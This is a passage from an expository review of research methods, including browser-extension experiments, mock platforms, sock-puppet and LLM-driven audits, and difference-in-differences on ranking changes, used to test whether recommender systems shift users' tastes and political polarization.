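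People told to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7%) than people told to keep theirs (20.9%). These rates are higher than the counts in the table imply, probably because they include people who received an assignment but didn't finish the first survey. Gauthier and colleagues calculated Lee bounds to check how much the difference in drop-out could affect the results. This method discards people from the group with fewer drop-outs until the rates match, once by removing the highest scorers and once by removing the lowest. Here it discards about 2.3% of those who stayed on their original feed. For a bell-shaped outcome, this moves the group's average by about 0.055 SD, so an effect of 0.12 SD could be as small as 0.07 or as large as 0.18. The researchers concluded from their own bounds that drop-out doesn't explain the results. However, the method assumes that a change of feed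 never keeps anyone in the study who would otherwise have quit.

Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who had loaded their feed fewer than ten times by the end of the ten days. This is risky, because a treatment that makes the feed duller or more upsetting can affect who reaches that minimum. They found no sign of unequal drop-out in either experiment. They also reminded participants every evening to check X, so their results describe people who may have read the feed more regularly than usual.

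Stray and colleagues lost the most participants. Only 55% of those who installed the extension kept it for a week, and 3,739 people, or 40% of the analysed sample, answered the January survey. The early losses came before any treatment and make the sample less typical, because people who keep a researcher's extension for months probably differ from those who remove it the same day.

Participants also had little exposure to the altered feeds. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so some participants did most of their scrolling on a phone, with the ordinary ranking. The extension recorded an average of about nine minutes of active use a day across the three platforms. Participants in the study of hostile posts had their X feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half had it open for under 20. The two studies measure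 time differently, but the gap is large enough that it could be one reason why the longer experiment found a smaller effect.

### Why one study moved polarization and the other didn't

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's algorithm on affective polarization, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by reordering the same platform's feed. A lack of data doesn't obviously explain the null result. The interval calculated from the p-value is roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD for turning the algorithm on. If people's warmth towards the other party changed by 2 points and their warmth towards their own stayed the same, the gap would change by about 0.06 SD in a sample like Stray and colleagues', which is outside that interval.

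But Gauthier and colleagues' index also includes which party people identify with. Few people change party in seven weeks, so including it may hide a small change in warmth. The interval is very narrow for so few people, which suggests that participants' second answers were very close to their first. Piccardi and colleagues asked only how people felt towards the other party, which is probably easier to change.

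The treatments differed even more. Pushing hostile posts down the feed removed nearly all of them from view. Switching between X's two tabs also changes the share of news and entertainment, among other things, and leaves plenty of hostile posts in both. In the earlier Twitter study, users rated tweets from both feeds, and the algorithm's selection was more hostile by only 0.24 SD. Gauthier and colleagues labelled posts by political leaning and type of account, not hostility, so they can't show how much hostile content their participants gained or lost. The two results are compatible if hostile posts make people colder towards the other party but X's algorithm in 2023 added too few of them to matter.

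The participants and the timing differed as well. One study took place in the summer before a presidential election and included only partisans with political feeds. The other took place in 2023 and included many Independents, though the polarization index covers only 3,337 of the 4,965 participants. Running both treatments on one group of users and asking them all the same questions would separate these explanations.

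Stray and colleagues describe their reduction of 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 points in the study of hostile posts, but they measured the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, while the other study measured only warmth towards the opposing party. About half of their reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. On warmth towards the opposing party alone, their effect would be around 0.7 or 0.8 points, about a third of the other estimate. The difference could be due to the smaller dose, fading over time or chance.

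### Changing what the recommender learns

Haroon, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an extension differently in *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. For a month, it played videos from a balanced set of news channels in the background while people used their computers. YouTube recorded these as views and began recommending more news. People then watched more news themselves, but surveys found no effect on their attitudes, including affective polarization.

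The extension altered the recommender's estimate of the user, which changed her feed. People watched more news when YouTube offered more of it, but that could happen without any change in their taste for news. The null result for attitudes also doesn't show whether that taste changed.

None of these experiments ended with a fixed menu, which could have shown whether people's tastes had changed. A week after the treatment ended, an extension could replace the first 40 posts in everyone's feed with the same unseen posts and record which ones people opened, liked or stopped to read. Replacing only a few posts wouldn't be enough, because the posts around them would still differ between the groups. The platform would also record people's responses to the test, which could alter their later feeds, so researchers repeating the test a month later would need to use a fresh random part of each group.

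## Test users on a mock platform

A mock platform is an imitation video site, news app or social feed that researchers build and pay volunteers to use. The researchers choose every item a participant can see, so they can easily show everyone the same final menu, and no company's recommender interferes between the treatment and the test. They can also log every menu, with each item's position, what the participant picked and how long she watched. The main drawback is that nobody visits such a site for its own sake, and most visits last only minutes.

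### Choices in building one

Researchers can show participants invented or real posts. Invented posts allow close control, because two versions can differ in a single sentence, but participants may notice that they are fake. Real posts are more convincing but differ from each other in many ways at once. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, along with the recommendations YouTube attached to each one. They kept only videos that took a liberal or a conservative side. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), reports that the people who sorted the videos agreed with each other 80 to 85% of the time.

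Researchers must next decide what, if anything, changes the menu. In the simplest designs, participants see the same posts in different orders. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, ten posts at a time. Ten posts have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the researchers used only the ten rotations of each list, which kept each post next to the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds that someone would pick it by about 40%. For example, a post that one person in four would pick at the top would be picked by about one in six lower down. Yet participants rated the post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality about the same in either position, and they rarely named position as a reason for their choice.

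Menus can also respond to the participant's last choice, as Liu and colleagues' did, or to everyone's activity on the site. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that changed with their collective activity. This design reproduces more of the feedback loop but brings back interference between participants, so ten separate runs of 50 people are closer to ten independent observations than to 500.

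Participants can choose what to watch, or the researchers can choose for them. Forced viewing shows how a video affects people in general, including those who would never have clicked on it. Free choice is more realistic, but it usually reduces the difference in exposure between groups, because people can avoid what they don't like. Researchers must also decide between one session and many. A single session is cheap and few participants drop out, but it can't measure effects that build up slowly.

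### Four experiments on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and used the site about a week later. Each person saw an opening video and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to four times. They could skip ahead after 30 seconds. A "balanced" menu had two videos from each side, while a "slanted" menu had three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The most liberal and most conservative thirds of participants always began with a video from their own side. The researchers randomly chose the starting side for the middle third.

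The slanted menus changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower with slanted menus than with balanced ones, and among liberals it was 6 points higher. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points. On a slanted menu, a random first pick matches the opening video 75% of the time, 25 points more than on a balanced menu. Each later menu leans towards the previous pick, so this excess halves every time, to 12.5, 6.25 and 3.1 points, and the average over four picks is 11.7. The menus alone could therefore have caused the whole change in viewing, just as Omar's sports clicks rose in case (a) because his app showed him more sport.

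In every group of liberals and conservatives, participants watched videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than random picking would predict. This preference was about as strong with balanced menus as with slanted ones, so there is no sign that a slanted session strengthened it.

The moderates with balanced menus came closest to a fixed-menu test. They always chose from two liberal and two conservative videos, regardless of their opening video. Those who started with a conservative video picked liberal videos about as often as those who started with a liberal one. However, the individual videos on offer still differed, and a single opening video is a very small treatment.

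The researchers measured attitudes with an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted menus detectably changed attitudes in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The menus had no consistent effect on trust in the media or affective polarization.

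These null results are fairly precise, because the first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.04, equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The opening video had larger effects on moderates, with some estimates two or three times the smallest menu effect the experiments could reliably detect, so the questions could measure a change in opinion.

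The recommendations that the researchers collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme from one video to the next, so the first three experiments couldn't test the theory that users slide towards ever more extreme videos. In a fourth, 1,032 people watched an assigned sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes, but the political side of the videos did affect moderates' attitudes.

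### What 23 minutes can and cannot rule out

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. They argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that algorithms polarize users.

Their results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect of a more slanted menu on the average person's view of these two issues. But the two groups' viewing differed much less than 23 minutes suggests. A 12-point difference over four picks amounts to about half a video, and for liberals the difference was a quarter of a video. A difference that small might have little effect even if a difference of a thousand videos would change people's views a lot.

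The long-run effect depends on how quickly the change from each session fades. Suppose each weekly session moves someone by 0.01 on the index, too little for these experiments to detect. If half of the accumulated change disappears between sessions, the total never exceeds 0.02. If only a tenth disappears, the total approaches 0.10, more than twice the smallest change the researchers could detect. A single session can't be used to measure fading. The first two experiments included a third survey a week after the session, but according to the 2023 version, the researchers didn't analyse those answers because they had found no substantial effect straight after viewing.

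The site also did not personalise its recommendations, which depended on the current video and not on the viewer's history. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, though these helped start the debate. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small, susceptible group, and that earlier versions of YouTube may have behaved differently.

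### News filtered by political leaning

A stronger contrast between feeds produced some effects on attitudes. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, collected thousands of real news articles about migration and removed the outlets' names. In a preliminary survey, people rated the opening lines of some of them. In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans repeatedly chose one of six articles to read. One group's recommender favoured articles that people with similar politics had liked. A second group's recommender drew half its suggestions from that pool and half from articles that other political groups had liked. Both also suggested articles similar to those the reader had already picked. The control group got random articles.

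Ludwig and colleagues measured ideological polarization as how far a person's answers to twelve questions about migration were from the midpoint. The like-minded recommender raised this by 0.17 in both countries (the SD was about 0.7). That estimate is for a reader with a political extremity of zero, but according to the paper the extremity scale starts at 1, so no such reader exists. For someone at the political centre, the published coefficients imply an increase of 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, or about 0.19 SD. At the average level of extremity, the increase is about 0.11 SD.

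The researchers concluded that the recommender polarized only moderates. However, the weaker effect on more extreme users wasn't statistically significant as a difference in either country, so the results are also compatible with a similar effect on everyone.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the political slant. The recommenders chose articles that somebody had liked, while the control group's articles weren't filtered this way, so the treated readers may have had better articles. Most users of the "balanced" recommender didn't read a more mixed set of articles than users of the like-minded one. Of five articles, left-wing Germans read an average of 2.82 that were popular with their own group under the balanced recommender and 2.84 under the like-minded one. Right-wing Americans were the clearest exception, at 2.04 and 4.84 respectively.

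The like-minded recommender had no significant effect on affective polarization in either country. Compared with random articles, the balanced one reduced it in Germany by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale for readers at the centre, but the researchers detected no such effect in the United States. Three of the eight main comparisons (two recommenders, two outcomes and two countries) were significant at the 5% level, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the researchers measured these attitudes only after the reading, so they couldn't adjust for the large differences between people beforehand.

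Ludwig and colleagues think that daily use over a long period could have larger effects. That is possible, but their participants used the recommender once, so the experiment gives no more information than Liu and colleagues' did about whether effects build up or fade.

### Predicted ratings that pull on people's own

Some recommenders display a predicted rating next to an item, such as "we think you'd give this four stars". In 2003, Cosley, Lam and colleagues reported in *Is seeing believing?* that people's ratings tended to move towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. People could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

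*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, participants watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards. The predicted rating they were shown acted as an anchor, pulling their own ratings towards it. The pull grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction, and it depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

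These results could mean that people enjoyed a programme more because they expected it to be good, or that they enjoyed it just as much as they otherwise would have but reported a higher number because they had seen one on the screen. In an invented example, everyone's honest rating of a programme is 3 stars, and ratings move 0.3 stars for each star of distortion. People who see a prediction of 4 then give it 3.3 on average. That average is the same whether they liked the programme more or only reported a higher number.

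*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, compared numerical predictions with graphical ones and found some evidence that the use of the rating scale matters. If people were copying the number, a prediction in a different format from the rating scale should influence their ratings less. It did, but no format removed the influence completely, and the researchers concluded that the match between the two scales was one of several causes.

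The remaining effect isn't necessarily a change in liking. A viewer can translate a picture back into a number. A viewer who is unsure how to rate a programme may also treat a trusted prediction as information about its quality, which would explain why perceived reliability mattered. The same researchers' paper, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, describes the anchored ratings as a distorted view of people's preferences.

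Two changes to the design would separate these explanations better. Researchers could reveal the prediction only after the programme has ended, when it could still affect people's memory of the programme but not their enjoyment while watching. They could also replace the rating scale with a fixed menu that included another episode of the same programme. If the people who had seen the inflated prediction picked that episode more often, the prediction would have affected their choices as well as their ratings.

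The distortion matters to platforms even if nobody's tastes change. In the example, a recommender that wrongly predicted 4 stars gets a rating of 3.3, so its measured error is 0.7 stars instead of 1. The recommender appears more accurate than it is, and it then learns from ratings that its own predictions altered.

### Realism, repetition and guessing the aim

Artificial conditions can make an effect look larger or smaller than it would be on a real platform. Paid participants who must watch at least 30 seconds of a political video probably pay more attention than they would at home, where many would have chosen football or closed the app. But a mock platform lacks the friends, favourite creators and accumulated history that may make a real recommender more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that people could guess a video's political side from its thumbnail more often than chance but far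 from reliably, especially for liberal videos about gun control. Participants who couldn't tell which side a video was on couldn't fully express a preference for either side.

Participants can guess a study's aim, and answer to suit it, more easily on a mock platform than on a live feed, because they are asked about gun control right after watching five videos about it. This could have inflated the effect of the opening video, since it was often obvious which side the video took. It is less likely to explain the null effect of the menus, because few people would notice whether two or three of four recommendations agreed with the last video. In the fourth experiment, participants gave their opinions just before and just after viewing, and some may have repeated their first answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real change.

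Repeated sessions would help with several of these problems, but they are expensive. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough suitable people for even one session, and think they were near the limit of what the survey companies could supply. They recruited 7,851 people for the first three experiments, and 6,044 remained after excluding repeat participants and people who hadn't engaged with the site.

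A smaller study could still measure tastes directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two recommenders on a mock video site covering a wide range of topics, pay them to use it for 20 minutes a day over a month, and then have everyone choose from the same menu of videos. Several hundred people per group would be enough to detect a difference of around 0.2 SD in their choices. Chan and colleagues showed everyone the same posts but had no earlier exposure to compare, while Liu and colleagues varied people's exposure but didn't give them a common menu at the end. Combining the two designs would cost much less than a field experiment on a live platform.

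## Audit the recommender with automated accounts

Researchers can also study a live recommender without recruiting participants. In an algorithmic audit, they create accounts called sock puppets, use software to make them behave like ordinary users, and record what the platform shows them. The audit shows how the recommender responds to a given history of searches, views and clicks, but not how recommendations affect people, because sock puppets have no preferences to change.

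On Ines's app, for example, an audit might find that an automated account that finishes three football clips is shown twice as much sport the next day. That would be good evidence of how the app responds to her viewing, but it wouldn't show whether two months of the resulting feed would make her like sport more. Finding that out requires studying people.

### How an audit works

1. Researchers create the accounts. The accounts' location and language can affect the results, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its browsers in Kyrgyz on machines inside the country.
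2. They train each account on a viewing history. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had each account watch 40 videos on one topic, for up to 30 minutes each. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, copied accounts after a single training run, so that the copies began the test with the same history.
3. Each account then follows a rule, such as always playing the first recommendation.
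4. The software records every recommendation. *Empire Amplifier* collected them from the homepage, search results, the sidebar beside each video and the videos that play automatically.
5. Researchers repeat the whole run with other accounts to measure how much recommendations vary by chance.

The last step matters because two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Suppose two such accounts have 70 of every 100 videos in common. If an account that likes cooking clips has 60 in common with an otherwise identical account that doesn't, only 10 of the 40 differing videos can be attributed to the likes.

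Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used twin accounts in this way to repeat earlier audits. One of these, more than three years old, had found that following a creator affected recommendations most. In early 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Changes to TikTok may not entirely explain the difference, because the results also depended on the metric and on small details of how the accounts behaved.

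Records that the researchers obtained through data-protection requests indicate that TikTok's recommender may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some runs. An auditor who didn't know this could conclude that liking has little effect on the feed, when the platform had only discounted likes from suspected bots. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months.

Platforms can also remove the tools that audits need. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), many YouTube audits relied on data that the company's API no longer supplies. Fake accounts also raise ethical problems, especially when they contact real people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a study whose 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, and argues that such users should be told about the deception afterwards. Accounts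 that only watch and record affect other people much less.

### Bots that copy a real user and then stop

Many audits give their accounts invented viewing histories that few real people would have, such as 100 conservative videos in a row. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) instead used real histories from October 2021 to December 2022, taken from Nielsen's panel of American desktop users. The same team had used this panel, over a different period, to study radical videos.

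The researchers selected 125 stretches of 120 consecutive videos. In 32 of them, the news viewing was almost entirely centrist. The other 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content and included nearly all the heaviest far-right viewing in the sample. The researchers classified people using only the first 60 videos, so that what people watched later couldn't affect which group they were in.

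Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos in the real user's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The second always chose the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 videos there, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran most sets of four bots two or three times. Because all four bots started with the same history, any systematic difference in their later viewing came from the rule each one followed.

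Each video got a partisan score based on its channel. The average score was zero, the SD was 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counted as far right. For each rule, the researchers calculated

user preference = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the recommended path.

A positive value means that the user's own path was further to the right than the recommended one.

| Rule after video 60 | Estimated preference | In SDs of video scores |
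|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three are positive, so following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices did. The figures are intercepts from a regression that also includes the numbers of centre, right and far-right videos in the training history, so they aren't simple averages across users. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with far-right viewing. For the top-sidebar rule, each far-right video in training added about 0.003 to the gap, so 30 of them would add about 0.09, or more than one SD. The gap also didn't widen over the 60 videos. An extra experiment on people who mostly watched far-left videos gave similar results.

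In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's, and this happened just as quickly when the far-right history was 120 videos long. Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe this as the recommender "forgetting". The homepage changed more slowly. A few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch, and the decline was slower after the longer history.

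In the audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick, training accounts on a topic clearly raised that topic's share of the homepage but had little effect on the recommendations beside each video. This suggests that the sidebar depends mostly on the video that is playing. If so, the sidebar had little personalization to lose, and the homepage result is better evidence of how long a user's history affects recommendations.

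### What the subtraction calls preference

The difference between the two paths measures a user's preference only if the recommender didn't help produce the user's path, and it may have done so in two ways.

The estimated preference can include the recommender's influence from before the records begin. Suppose two people watch identical far-right videos in 2022, with an average score of 0.20, and the bots that copy them and then follow recommendations average 0.12. The formula gives both people a preference of 0.08 (0.20 − 0.12), even if the first liked such videos before she ever used YouTube and the second acquired the taste from recommendations in 2018, because both tastes were already in place when the bots began copying.

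The recommender may also have supplied the videos the user watched during the test. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in every sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random watches a far-right video 10% of the time, while a user who always picks one of those three watches them 100% of the time. The formula counts the 90-point difference as her preference, even though YouTube recommended every one of those videos. Without the recommendations, she might have searched for similar videos or watched something else.

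The study therefore compares a person who chooses with a bot that clicks blindly. It doesn't compare her with the same person on a YouTube without recommendations, or with the person she would have been if YouTube had never recommended political videos to her. It does provide good evidence that in early 2023, a user who just accepted YouTube's recommendations would usually have seen videos that were less partisan than those heavy partisan viewers chose for themselves.

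Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their conclusions apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, and the viewing histories they used exclude phones. The bots also watched each video for half as long as the real user had, up to ten minutes, which compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A recommender that uses the timing of visits might respond differently to viewing at a normal pace.

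### Why another audit seemed to find the opposite

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and followed the top recommendation for up to 20 videos.

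The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. As the very-right accounts followed recommendations, the share of very-right videos rose by 37%, but there was no comparable rise for the very-left accounts. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier studies had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

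Recommendations also became slightly more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. Haroon and colleagues call these shifts small.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared recommendations with. Haroon and colleagues asked whether recommendations leaned the same way as an account's history, and whether later recommendations were more extreme than the first. Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked whether recommendations were more extreme than what the user went on to watch. In the earlier example, recommendations averaging 0.12 are clearly partisan compared with a neutral score of zero, but moderate compared with a user at 0.20.

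The results of the larger audit fit both descriptions. Its measure of congeniality is the slope of a line relating the slant of the training videos to the slant of the recommendations. A slope of 1 would mean that the recommendations matched the slant of the training videos, and a slope of 0 would mean that they were neutral or evenly mixed. The slope was 0.58 for the first homepage video and 0.36 for the first eight, so the homepage leaned towards the account's politics, but less strongly than the training videos did.

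The two studies also used different viewing histories. Accounts trained only on very-right politics have more uniform histories than nearly all real viewers. In the other study, 12,969 real histories contained at least a minute of news, and only 144 of those were heavy in far-right videos. Neither study's accounts chose videos as people do, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

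Audits also disagree about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues trained some accounts on equal amounts of very-left and very-right videos and found that their homepages leaned heavily to the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 accounts in six political groups and reached the opposite conclusion. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* adds another benchmark, the mix of videos predicted from views, likes, shares and similar figures. More Republican videos than predicted would be evidence that popularity alone doesn't explain the skew, but wouldn't show whether the recommender changed anyone's politics.

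### Language models as users

A fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video, is a crude imitation of a person. Some recent audits use a large language model to choose each account's actions.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts with interests in flat-earth claims, vaccines, climate change or American politics. Most accounts also had an interest in cooking, as a neutral comparison. The language model GPT-4.1 read each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

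TikTok personalised recommendations much more strongly for cooking than for climate change, vaccines or the flat earth, which it tended to play down. Unlike those three topics, it strongly reinforced American politics, and its recommendations drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas earlier audits had found a drift to the right. Most of these accounts ran in September 2025, so the platform, current events or the method could explain the difference.

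The researchers checked the model against 350 hand-labelled videos. It identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time, so it can usually tell a pro-vaccine video from an anti-vaccine one. The check doesn't show that the accounts behave like people with those views, and few people like and bookmark every video they agree with.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model more freedom. They ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, sex, location, education and political type drawn from census and survey data. GPT-4o read each post and decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account browsed both the algorithmic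 and the chronological feed every day.

The algorithmic feed had more right-leaning posts than the chronological one (about 18.4% against 14.9%), more toxic posts (5.4% against 3.9%) and more polarising posts (18.5% against 14.0%). The share of left-leaning posts didn't differ detectably between the two feeds. The increase in toxic posts came from the left-leaning personas, for whom such posts were 80% more common in the algorithmic feed.

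Only part of this audit depends on how well GPT-4o imitates people. Morosini and colleagues gave some accounts with the same persona a different displayed age, sex or location, to see whether X treated them differently. The same instructions controlled all of these accounts, so any bias in GPT-4o's behaviour should largely cancel out when they are compared. They say they don't know how closely GPT-4o matches human behaviour, but argue that their method needs only a fixed pattern of behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation.

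That defence is weaker for the figures on toxic and right-leaning posts. What the accounts like and follow affects what X sends them next, and the instructions told the model to respond in some way to at least one in every five posts. If GPT-4o exaggerates how often a progressive would engage with angry posts about Republicans, the audit overestimates how many such posts progressives see. One comparison with real users is reassuring. In the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the same person's chronological feed, and the difference for the agents was about 3.5 points.

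Neither of these audits compared its accounts' choices with those of matching people who saw the same posts. Researchers could do this with the logs from browser-extension experiments by describing a participant to the model, showing it the posts she saw and comparing its likes and follows with hers. Ideally, nobody would have used that participant's data to write the model's instructions. Developers of simulated users for testing recommenders face the same problem. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which describes one such simulator, cautions that its results don't establish psychological validity or predict how live A/B tests would rank different recommenders.

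Even an automated account that perfectly imitated someone's current choices wouldn't show whether a recommender changes that person's preferences. In the audit of X, the persona's instructions stayed the same throughout, so the account judged posts by the same standard on the last day as on the first. This helps isolate the recommender's behaviour. If researchers instead let the model's tastes change as it saw more posts, they would be measuring how the model changes, and would need human data to know whether people change in the same way.

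### From an audit to an experiment on people

Researchers can use an audit to decide what to test on people and how large a treatment to use. Liu and colleagues made the slanted and balanced menus for their mock-platform experiments by pruning and rewiring YouTube's real network of recommendations.

A new experiment could use the figures from X to set a realistic dose. The share of polarising posts was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, which is about 7 extra posts a day for someone who sees 158, the average in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments. In one of those experiments, the extension added about 4 hostile posts a day and made people colder towards the other party, though the experiment's definition of hostility differed from the audit's definition of polarising content. The new experiment could add 7 polarising posts a day to the feeds of a random half of participants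 for two months, then offer everyone the same menu of unseen posts. If the two groups chose differently, that would be evidence that a change of the size the audit measured can alter tastes.

Audits can also find ways to change what a real platform shows people. Liu, Wu and Resnick trained accounts on an unwanted topic and then tried several ways of removing it from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, cutting homepage recommendations of the topic by 88% on average. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know the button existed.

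Researchers could pay a random half of their volunteers to click the button whenever a chosen topic appeared, keep this up for two months, and then give both halves a fixed menu that included the topic. The audit gives them reason to expect a large difference in exposure before they pay anyone. But it doesn't show how consistently people will click the button or whether they will look for the topic elsewhere, so the experiment would still have to record what both groups saw.

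## Use outages, bans and ranking changes

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone at once, or a court blocks the platform overnight, what millions of people see changes for reasons that have little to do with their tastes. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment, which *Quasi-experimental Designs for Assessing Response on Social Media to Policy Changes* (2020) defines as a condition in observed data that approximates a randomised experiment. Unlike audits, these events affect real people, often across a whole country and for years. But nobody assigned people at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group and argue that it's fair.

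### Difference-in-differences

In a hypothetical example, an app starts to favour posts that people share. Researchers have surveys from before and after the change, and they measure affective polarization as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing party on a 100-point feeling thermometer.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's users | 40 | 45 | +5 |
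| Non-users | 34 | 37 | +3 |
| Difference | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The users' polarization rose by 5 points, but the non-users' rose by 3 without the new ranking, perhaps because of an election. Comparing the groups only after the change would give 8 points, most of which was there beforehand. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-users' change from the users' change, giving an effect of 2 points. As a regression, the same calculation is

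Y = α + β₁(User × After) + β₂ User + β₃ After,

where User and After are each 1 or 0. Here α is 34, β₂ is 6, β₃ is 3, and β₁, the effect, is 2.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the users' polarization would also have risen by 3 points without the new ranking. But if the app's users follow politics closely, the election alone might have raised theirs by 5 points. The table would then look the same even though the ranking had no effect. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this can't prove it because those years didn't include this election.

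The groups also need to contain the same sorts of people throughout. If angry people join the app after the change, the average anger of its users rises without anyone becoming angrier. Users and non-users can also influence each other, which can bias the estimate.

### What each event changes

| Event | What differs between people or dates | What else changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking change | Which items the feed shows, and in what order | What publishers write, once they see what spreads |
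| Outage or ban | Whether people can use the platform at all | Friends' posts, messages, adverts, and whatever people do instead |
| Staggered launch | When people first get access | All of the above, for a whole community |

Of the three, only a ranking change isolates the recommender's effect. If Ines cared less about sport after her app was banned, anything in the last column could be the reason.

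### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions". The new ranking gave more weight to shares and reactions and less to clicks, and it lowered the rank of content from people outside the user's circle of friends. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) used surveys to test whether the change polarized people.

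In the model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity score and a click followed by a share adds 1 + η. Facebook's change amounts to a larger η. People with more extreme views share more political news, so raising η moves extreme articles up the ranking for everyone. If moderates and extremists shared equally often, as they may with film tips, raising η would have the opposite effect and concentrate clicks near the middle. The model keeps each person's views fixed and measures polarization by how differently the left and the right click. It therefore predicts changes in exposure and choice, and only the surveys test whether attitudes also changed.

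For Italy, Germano and colleagues used regular Ipsos polls of representative samples of adults. Their regression has the form shown above, with an indicator for forming opinions via the internet in place of "User". For the United States, they compared Facebook users with non-users. They conclude that the change contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarization in both countries.

The US comparison tracks exposure to the change more closely, since many Italians who form opinions online may not have used Facebook much. Italy also held a general election on 4 March 2018, weeks after the announcement. The regression removes anything that affected everyone equally in a given month, but if the campaign affected people who form opinions online more than others, β₁ would include that difference.

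*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) studied the same change with Facebook's own data. Meta gave approved researchers monthly counts of how often users saw and shared each web link, split into five groups by users' political leaning. These data come closer to measuring preferences because they include exposure. Shaw used the 35 most-shared American news outlets from January 2017 to January 2019, covering about 811,000 articles and 1.2 billion shares.

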